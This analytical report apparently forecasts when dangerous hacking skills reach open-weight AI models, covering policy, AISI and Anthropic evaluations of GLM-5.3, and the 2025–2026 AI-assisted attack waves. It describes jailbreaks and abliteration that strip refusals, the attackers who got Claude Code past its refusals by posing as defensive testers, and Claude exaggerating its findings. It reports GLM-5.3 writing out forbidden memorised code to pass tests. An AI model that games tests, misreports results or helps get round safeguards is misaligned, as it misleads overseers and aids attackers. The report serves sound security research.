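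*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by mid-October, the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the list over distillation. Mozilla said that Washington "debated a ban and declined it". Officials and lawmakers turned to purchasing restrictions and support for American open models instead.

The White House also exempted American open-weight models from its August framework, which asks developers of closed models with state-of-the-art hacking skills to submit them voluntarily for testing before release (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because developers can't fix or withdraw open-weight models after release as they can closed ones. Open-weight models could face review later if their capabilities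 jump, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

By December, Congress was considering three bills that would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That could discourage open releases in particular, since a publisher cannot monitor or correct other people's copies. Most of that bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, and Congress had passed none of the three bills by 4 December. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

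Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, thinks bans on them are impossible in practice. He argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that if the United States forbade open models above a certain size, another country would eventually train and publish one. He is probably right about a ban by the United States alone. But a temporary restriction can still delay the release of such models, and restrictions by both the United States and China would cover most of the few developers that can get near the frontier.

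For that reason, China's policy may matter more than America's. In October the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws, according to AsiaOne. It is unclear whether the final rules would treat the weights of a general-purpose model as such a tool. If they did, Chinese labs might have to withhold the models that have been setting this report's open-weight dates.

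### Can open developers afford to keep up?

Lambert expects money to matter more than regulation. Many individuals, companies and governments want open models, but the supply depends on whether anyone can afford to keep giving them away. He predicts in Interconnects that Chinese open-weight labs will have trouble raising funds first, possibly before the end of 2026, and that their models' progress will slow three to nine months later. If funding ran short in December 2026, the slowdown would appear between March and September 2027.

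He also expects closed labs to learn more from their customers. People who use programming agents at work steadily supply real tasks and feedback that the developer can use for training. A lab whose model runs on other people's machines gets much less of this. Lambert noted in April that the skills labs want to teach next, in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, depend more on private data than programming does.

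Lambert himself makes much of the case against this forecast. He is surprised that the closed labs, despite having far more computing power, did not pull clearly ahead in late 2025 and early 2026. Part of the explanation is that American labs pay enormous sums for new training data and simulated tasks, which Lambert says fast followers, often Chinese, later buy at a steep discount.

Some publishers also don't need their models to make money. Alibaba and Amazon have other businesses, and governments may pay for open models to avoid depending on a few foreign companies. Lambert points out that training a model near the frontier costs little compared with serving it at scale, so a rich sponsor could keep open releases going even if several start-ups failed.

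The evidence up to December 2026 is mixed. DeepSeek's price rise and Alibaba's closed flagship both fit Lambert's prediction, although each has other plausible explanations. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a shorter lag at release than Kimi K3, so there was no sign of a slowdown yet, but Lambert's forecast does not require one before 2027. Dborin's *Prediction* made the opposite forecast. It extended the trend in the gap between open and closed models and concluded that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but the best one was still 93 days behind on that day.

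A funding squeeze would more likely reduce the number of publishers than eliminate them. Open-weight models would still arrive, but later, perhaps with Ergo's six-month lag.

### What to use instead of a fixed lag

Projecting open-weight capabilities with a fixed lag assumes that model weights are certain to be published. A better projection would estimate, for each level of capability, the chance that a developer at that level will publish its weights, and the delay if it does.

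Suppose three labs reach a level four, six and eight months after first arrival, and each either publishes a month later or not at all. If they decide independently, the chance that open weights are available by a given month is as follows:

| Chance that each lab publishes | By month 5 | By month 7 | By month 9 | None of the three publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
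| 50% | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 48.8% | 51.2% |

Even if each lab has a 50% chance of publishing its weights, open weights will probably be available within nine months. But the labs' decisions are not independent, because a new Chinese law or a serious cyberattack could make all of them hold back at once. If the three labs always made the same choice, the chance that none of them published would be 50%, four times the chance in the table.

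If none of them publishes, the capability will probably still reach open weights eventually, because training a model to a given level gets cheaper over time and more developers can do it. The projection should therefore include a long delay for this case.

Developers have already published the weights of GPT-5-class models, so the chance of publication no longer matters for them. The chance that developers will publish models with more advanced general skills is still high, since several developers in three countries published large models in the second half of 2026. It should be lower for hacking, where Moonshot has shown that a lab can release a model while deliberately holding back part of one skill.

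## How soon do dangerous autonomous skills reach open-weight models?

Open-weight models reached a dangerous level of autonomous hacking skill between August and November 2026, about five to seven months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The date depends on whether the threshold is building a working attack on one program or compromising a whole network. Public evidence on biology and self-replication is much more limited, and is not enough to estimate a lag in months.

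### AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

In July 2026 AISI published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. It tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, probably the two leading open-weight models, on 70 narrow tasks such as finding flaws in software, working out what a program does without its source code, and breaking ciphers. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years of it, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

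AISI also ran both models ten times on "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview was the first to finish. The target network has about 20 machines in four sections.

| Test | Open-weight model | Result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| 70 narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
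| 32-step attack | GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| 32-step attack | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline lag of four to seven months comes from GLM-5.2's two results. AISI had found lags of six to ten months in unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Both models were further behind on the long attack than on the narrow tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks, so it treats the long-attack result as weaker evidence. But seven months is probably still the more relevant figure for forecasting autonomous agents, because that forecast depends on how well they carry out long attacks.

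AISI made little effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The four-month lag behind Opus 4.6 shows how quickly open-weight models caught up with what came before those jumps. They could match every model up to February on schedule and still take much longer to match the next one.

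The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could buy 71 runs with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra runs help if a model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

### Two broader estimates

The Cyber ECI is a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's capability index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that the best open-weight model on this index, GLM-5.3, matches the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 is the successor to GLM-5.2. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for general capability in early 2026. The two figures cover different periods, so they are only weak evidence that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than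 in other skills. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which was six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber.

Mozilla used METR's data to estimate that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind the best closed models on time horizon, which measures autonomy more than danger. METR has found that time horizons have doubled roughly that often since 2023, so an open-weight model would manage tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. METR's confidence intervals are so wide that an error in one model's horizon could erase the lag or double it, but models that attempt the same tasks share some of the error, which makes the lag less uncertain than the intervals suggest.

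### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, warning that the model was highly capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained this skill by having the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

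In Commey's model, with the same values as before, a two-week window gives defenders enough time in about 7% of cases. Organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were better placed because they had been using Mythos Preview to find flaws since April.

Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them with hardly any conditions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3. At one byte per parameter, the weights fill half the memory of a single server with eight H100 chips. Renting that server would cost $24 an hour at the $3 per chip assumed earlier, so many more people can afford to run GLM-5.3 than Kimi K3.

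Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 were impressive but narrow. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that the model also found 2,436 flaws in 269 real software projects. GLM-5.3 did less well than Western models on other security and programming benchmarks. The comparison with Fable 5 may also overstate GLM-5.3's relative ability, because the public version of Fable 5 has filters.

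CAISI tested GLM-5.3 and concluded on 17 September that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which is separate from the British AISI, reported on 30 October that the model's skill at developing attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The strongest claim comes from Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they call Mythos Preview the first model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish by itself, and write that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Vonk (2026) sets out their results in *Open weights, no brakes*. On ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts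 and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks that involve taking control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never succeeded. One Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer.

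Epoch AI ran a test closer to what an attacker might do. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and attackers can study the fix to learn about the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. It worked by itself for up to 48 hours per version, and each success cost about $1,000 in computing. Preparing the experiment cost over $100,000. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about the same outlay.

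The six-out-of-six result slightly overstates the method's reliability, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on one additional, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. Without that flaw, GLM-5.3 would have had to find another to succeed.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 in simulated networks on 13 multistage attacks modelled on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). It still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne, 2026, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The lag on this test is about eight months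 if GPT-5.2 did as well as GLM-5.3, and shorter if closed models didn't reach that level until 2026.

### Level with Mythos Preview, or six months behind?

Anthropic's results and Epoch AI's index appear to contradict each other. Mythos Preview came out on 7 April and GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so if the two models are equally skilled, the lag is a little under five months. A lag of six to seven months would instead put GLM-5.3 level with Opus 4.6 and its contemporaries, which were the best closed models at that time and are much weaker than Mythos Preview.

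Epoch AI's way of measuring the lag may explain part of the difference. Writing in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) compared "today's best open-weight model" with closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mythos Preview had been announced 199 days, or six and a half months, before. Epoch AI's general index counts from the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. If its cyber index does the same, we would expect a lag of six to seven months if GLM-5.3 had matched every closed model before Mythos Preview but not Mythos Preview itself. That would put GLM-5.3 closer to Mythos Preview than a count from August suggests, but still below it.

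The rest of the difference comes from what the tests measure:

| Evaluator | What the test measures | GLM-5.3's result | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasano and colleagues | Complete attacks built from known flaws in one component | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Fasano and colleagues | Taking control of open-source programs | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6%; Opus 4.6: 0% |
| Barry | One score from many cyber benchmarks | Best open-weight model | Same level 6–7 months earlier |
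| Pogorelec, on Irregular's tests | Multistage attacks on simulated networks | 3 of 13 scenarios | Same progression from December 2025 |

Anthropic tested only one stage of an attack, turning a software flaw into a working exploit, and Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 heavily in closely related skills. A combined index also includes tasks that Z.ai may have neglected. A model can therefore match Mythos Preview at building exploits while being half a year behind it overall.

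Even on the same benchmark, results depend on the scoring method. Mythos Preview scored only about 14% on ExploitBench because Anthropic counted only complete attacks. It scored 57% when CAISI gave partial credit for each stage of an attack on the same 41 flaws, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. If GLM-5.3 doubled its predecessor's score on CAISI's measure, as it did in the Japanese tests, it would reach about 43%, level with GPT-5.5 and well short of Mythos Preview.

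Anthropic's numbers are also small. The difference between 50 and 56 successes means little, because chance alone would typically produce a difference of about ten. The claim that GLM-5.3 crossed a threshold that GLM-5.2 had not is less certain. If each model tried each of the 100 tasks once, the claim rests on four successes by GLM-5.3 and none by GLM-5.2. If two equally skilled models had four successes between them, all four would be GLM-5.3's about 6% of the time.

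Anthropic sells competing models and wants tighter controls, so it benefits from a finding that a free Chinese model is dangerous and poorly protected, but that doesn't make the finding wrong. Epoch AI has no competing model, and its Firefox experiment supports the central point that GLM-5.3 can build serious attacks with little human help. But Epoch AI's failure against Chrome suggests a limit to the comparison. Attacking one component of a browser, starting from a known flaw, is much easier than breaking into the whole browser as people use it.

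Open-weight models seem to have taken longer to catch up on long attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first to match Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges, which have stronger security measures than the older ones, though neither model completed the hardest range. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, just under five months after Mythos 5 was released and almost seven months after Mythos Preview was announced.

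Open-weight models probably matched Mythos Preview at building attacks by the end of August 2026, and probably came close to its skill at whole-network attacks in November. Both dates are earlier than 2027–2028, when the Longterm Wiki's table has open-weight models reaching dangerous autonomy.

### How safeguards come off

Z.ai said it protects GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring normally run on the developer's servers, so people who download the weights get only the refusal training.

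Refusal training can be weak even before anyone tampers with it. CAISI put 30 openly malicious requests to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them, even when CAISI used published jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved building attacks but didn't state a malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused none of them in up to 300 turns. The model had learned to recognise bad intentions from the wording of a request, so an attacker can avoid refusals by not stating them.

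Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The difference partly reflects how the models are distributed, because Anthropic can put extra filters around Claude, while Z.ai cannot put any around a downloaded copy. Irregular saw no refusals in its 13 scenarios. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through hosting companies, including Z.ai, and presented their work as a security exercise. None of the hosts blocked it, so monitoring by hosts protects less than it could.

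Anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals permanently, often by abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress refusal. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, and only one person has to pay it because others can then use the modified weights. CAISI tested only prompting, so it calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

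CAISI switched off the outer safeguards of closed models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 before testing them, because it wanted to measure their full skill. Members of the public cannot do that, and most never had access to Mythos Preview at all. GLM-5.3 may have been the first model this skilled that they could use without a filter, so the lag of nearly five months mainly measures how long defenders with special access were ahead.

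### Cheating in tests

A model can score well on a hacking test without having the skill it is meant to measure. To test GLM-5.3, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. The model had seen much of that code in training, so it could compare the altered version with the original from memory. Remembered code contributed to the answer in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Sometimes it provided an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already worked out, so fewer than 80% of those runs would have failed without it.

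Irregular had not forbidden this. In separate tests, it forbade GLM-5.3 to write out remembered code, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular regards this as reward hacking, in which a model scores well by breaking the rules that make the score meaningful. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the code is in the model's weights.

Memory inflates estimates of what a model could do to unfamiliar software, such as a company's private systems. Its effect on the lag is less clear. Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too, and if leaders and followers gain equally, the lag stays about the same. It looks too short only if the follower relies on memory more. GLM-5.3's score on CyberGym may partly reflect memory, since the test uses known flaws. Anthropic's results on ExploitBench may too, to a lesser degree, since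 its flaws are public and date from 2024 onwards.

The Firefox experiment is much less vulnerable to contamination from training data. Mozilla published the fixes in September and October, after Z.ai had released the weights, so they could not have been in GLM-5.3's training data. The model may have memorized the surrounding code, but any attacker who had read that code could have remembered it too.

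An agent that breaks a rule to pass a test may also break rules set by the company that deploys it. Irregular advises operators to check how reliably a model stays within its limits before giving it wider access, and to monitor its reasoning as well as its results.

### Biology and self-replication

AISI states that its cyber results support no inferences about other capabilities. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models, but fewer than other Chinese models. The test measured how willing the model was to help without checking whether its answers were correct, and it provides no estimate of when open-weight models could give a novice useful help with a pathogen.

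In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, compared with 93% for Mythos Preview and 96% for GPT-5.5. These scores give some indication of scientific knowledge, but they are all near the ceiling, so they reveal little about the lag. They also don't show whether a model can plan an experiment or explain why one failed, which AISI's biological tests of frontier models are meant to measure.

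The lag could be longer or shorter in biology than in hacking. A computer can check whether an attack on a program works, so a lab can improve a model's hacking through extensive automated practice, as Z.ai did. Laboratory biology has no such quick check, which could leave followers further behind. Filtering may also work better in biology than it did on Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill, because a developer could probably cut material on dangerous pathogens without making its model worse at most jobs. But much of what a novice needs is written down, and a follower can learn from text without expensive practice, which could shorten the lag.

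The evidence on self-replication is weaker still, because AISI's results on simplified replication tasks are for frontier models and do not give a lag for open-weight ones. To copy itself, a closed model would first have to get its weights out of its developer's servers, which is probably one of the hardest steps, whereas an open-weight model could simply download its own. It would then need to obtain computing power, though a model of GLM-5.3's size needs only one server. An open-weight model could therefore spread at a lower level of skill than a closed one, in which case a lag calculated from equal test scores would give too late a date.

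An evaluator could measure either lag by giving open-weight models the tests that AISI already uses on frontier models. The evaluator would first have to remove the models' refusals, because a model that refuses to answer a question about a virus gets the same score as one that can't answer it.

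## When can malicious actors be said to have a capability?

By the end of August 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that builds attacks on software about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Criminals could download it too, but whether they then "had" the capability depends on what the word means:

- **access**: they can get a model with the capability and run it or send it requests;
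- **use**: they use it in real attacks;
- **new harm**: it lets them do damage that they could not have done without it.

These dates can be years apart. Criminals have had access to a GPT-5-class model since OpenAI began selling GPT-5 to the public in August 2025, although the Longterm Wiki's table gives 2028–2030 for malicious actors. That access doesn't establish what they could do with the model under OpenAI's monitoring.

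New harm is the hardest to establish, because it requires a comparison with what the same people would have managed without AI. The harm an attacker does in a month is roughly

H = N × p × D

where N is the number of attacks, p the chance that each succeeds and D the average damage from a success. Suppose a gang makes ten attempts a month and one in ten works. With AI it makes 100 attempts and one in 20 works. The gang now has five successes a month instead of one, even though its attacks have become less reliable and none of them uses a new technique. AI can therefore increase harm a great deal without making any new kind of harm possible.

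### States, criminal groups and individuals

The research organisation RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, summarises them as follows:

| Class | Typical attacker | Budget | People and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist | Up to $1,000 | Several days |
| 2 | Professional hacker or capable group, choosing easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks |
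| 3 | Leading criminal group, terrorist organisation or insider | Up to $1 million | About 10 professionals, several months |
| 4 | State-sponsored group or intelligence agency | Up to $10 million | About 100 people, a year |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, on a top priority | Up to $1 billion | About 1,000 people, several years |

Their aims differ as well. States mostly want secrets or the ability to disrupt an enemy, and often need to stay hidden for months. Criminal groups want money and will drop a difficult target for an easier one. Individuals have all sorts of motives. A few want to kill as many people as possible, but they seldom have the skill or money to do it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change these goals fundamentally, but highly likely to let attackers work faster, more efficiently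 and at a larger scale.

AI changes what each budget can buy. At the $24 an hour assumed earlier for a server that can run GLM-5.3, a hobbyist's $1,000 pays for about 42 hours. Each working attack in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, described earlier, also cost about $1,000, but the preparation cost more than $100,000, which takes a class 3 budget. If somebody else does the preparation and publishes the result, the hobbyist needs only the $1,000.

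### Five routes to a model

In Commey's model, an attacker waits only as long as the fastest available route to a capability takes. Malicious actors therefore need not be the last to get it, since only one of the main routes requires a developer to publish weights.

An attacker can misuse a closed service by hiding the purpose of a request or bypassing the safeguards. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls safeguards on such services "modestly effective" and describes a continuing arms race over them. The developer can ban users it catches, so this route suits attackers who can tolerate losing accounts.

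Resold and stolen accounts make bans less effective. A reseller passes on requests from many customers, so the developer sees only the reseller's account and may never learn who is behind a request. Stolen accounts can also expose models on restricted release, because every approved organisation has staff and passwords that an attacker can target. Suppose 200 organisations have access to a model and each has an independent 0.2% chance per month of losing control of an account. The chance that at least one loses control in a given month is 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 33%.

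Stealing the weights gives an attacker the model without any of the developer's controls. Dean defines a developer's security level by the strongest class of attacker that it could stop, with 95% probability, from stealing its weights in an attempt lasting up to two months. In December 2024 he put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2, partly because he assumed that around 1,000 employees at such a company could interact with the weights in their daily work. He thought Google might be at level 3. On these estimates, a leading criminal group had a fair chance of stealing a frontier model from a start-up, and a state had a better chance.

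Developers can make model weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave a data centre. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a thief could copy Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights in about 31 hours. At one megabit per second, this would take about 130 days, which gives the developer much longer to notice. Research secrets are harder to protect, because an employee can remember the most valuable ones. But a thief who has only those secrets must still pay to train a model.

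In Dean's scenario, a forecast from April 2025, China steals the leading American model in early 2027. Dean also polled security professionals anonymously at workshops and found a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. He took this as a sign that companies were far from secure against states. Anyone who stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet, so its appearance in public is a poor guide to when a state got it.

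A state may not need to steal a model if its own companies are close to the frontier. Chinese labs reached GPT-5's level in April 2026, and Alibaba's decision not to release Qwen4-Max's weights would not stop the Chinese government from seeking access. American agencies could also seek access to American labs' models, and whether their operations count as malicious depends on who is judging. There is no public evidence of when either government first used its own country's best models in an attack.

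The remaining route, open weights, matters most to people who have no insider, no state backing and no reliable supply of accounts.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In the first well-documented large case, attackers used a closed service, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, against roughly 30 targets around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Two months later, it published its findings and attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

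Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the attackers got past Claude's refusals. They split the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. The attackers breached only a few of their targets.

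Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the work by itself, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. If the remaining 10 to 20% took people a proportional amount of time, the same staff could have run five to ten times as many operations. But the estimate doesn't measure how much of the necessary skill the AI supplied. People still chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so somebody had to check its results.

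Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported that outside experts disagreed over how autonomous the operation had been. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* criticised Anthropic for publishing no technical indicators, such as the addresses the attackers used, so other organisations could not check whether they had been victims too. It also said the claims were unsurprising, since hacking has much in common with the programming that Claude Code already did well.

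The AI researcher Yann LeCun went further and accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. The campaign is an odd example to use against open models, because the attackers used Anthropic's own closed product. The missing indicators are a stronger reason for caution, because without them the 80 to 90% estimate rests on Anthropic's word. The more modest claim that a capable group used a commercial agent in real intrusions needs much less proof and is easy to believe.

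Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 had described an earlier case, in which a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. Both cases came more than six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks, so attackers evidently don't wait for a model that can carry out an entire attack.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

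A year later, attackers no longer had to build such a system themselves. In the summer of 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 published Artex, a free program for testing an organisation's security. The user chooses an AI model and states a goal in ordinary language, and the model plans the attack and carries it out through several agents. Artex contains no model of its own, but works with closed models such as Claude and GPT as well as with DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi.

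The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert from 13 November, reports that attackers were misusing the tool by August. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, financially motivated attackers used ARTEX to steal the personal data of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Both criminals and states use the tool, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026).

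The alert also covers a breach affecting customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup. According to the FBI's original document, the breach gave attackers access to the systems of more than 2,250 further organisations. The text reprinted six days later in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins to those systems, so that figure should not be read as a count of victims.

Artex's developer took down the original version on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition stayed in circulation. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet. This is a count of installations rather than attackers, and some of the owners may be legitimate testers. Still, it shows that the tool around a model can be as hard to recall as the model's weights.

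The FBI found that DeepSeek's small Flash models dominated on the Artex systems that attackers controlled, because the models were cheap and capable enough, and did not refuse work presented as security testing. A forecast based only on the strongest open-weight model may therefore miss the models that attackers use. Flash models are still fairly capable, since DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored higher than the released Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws.

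Britain's NCSC published its assessment, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), on 24 November. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency named Artex as the main tool and listed five others. Attackers were combining such tools with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers, so even in this wave they did not rely only on open weights.

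On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) extended the warning beyond Artex. (A Trump administration order requires the term "super intelligence" for AI, regardless of how capable the models are.) The FBI described largely automated campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) points out that the FBI did not identify the attackers or their American targets. Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had said that it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools.

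Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, shows fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June. There were 303 in September (about ten a day), according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), and 830 in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day).

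We don't know how much of the rise is due to AI. Nippon.com reports that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI tools, but the regulator published no count of these. One attack on a cloud provider can lead to reports from many of its customers, and companies that read about other breaches may look harder for their own. The widely quoted total of 260 million people affected since April counts some people several times, but the data also leave out financial and telecommunications firms. A fivefold jump in a month is too large to dismiss, and it fits the British and American timing, but these problems make it weaker evidence about AI than it first appears.

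People can also easily blame AI for too much. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic, banks and the National Security Agency just as the FBI issued its Artex alert. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence connecting the outages to the tool.

### Faster and cheaper, but not new

The NCSC found that attackers weren't exploiting any new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker couldn't already get. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. But the FBI warned that Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once.

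These statements are compatible if they refer to different people, since a technique that is routine for a professional gang may be new to an amateur. The NCSC was comparing the tools with what typical attackers have, while the FBI was describing people below that level. By November, AI had added little to the world's total hacking skill, but it may have added a lot to what a particular novice could do compared with July. But the FBI did not say how many of the known attacks came from novices, so its claim is better evidence of what the tool makes possible than of what has happened.

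The FBI's list of methods supports the NCSC's view of the attacks themselves. Attackers used weak administrator passwords, passwords left in web page code, stolen login details and well-known types of software flaw. Ordinary security software blocked some of their attempts to move deeper into a network. The tools produced a lot of suspicious traffic, which makes them easy to detect, but a three-hour attack leaves defenders little time to respond. The NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

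Data on software flaws show a similar pattern. By mid-November, people had recorded more than 100,000 new flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to the security firm VulnCheck, which attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, which implies about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025.

The share could still rise as attackers work through the backlog. It also excludes many of the autumn attacks, because lists of software flaws don't include weak passwords or badly configured accounts. The same distinction explains why the British statements seem to conflict. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the discovery of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported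 that attacks had risen since September. Attackers could have become much more active without making much use of the newly found flaws.

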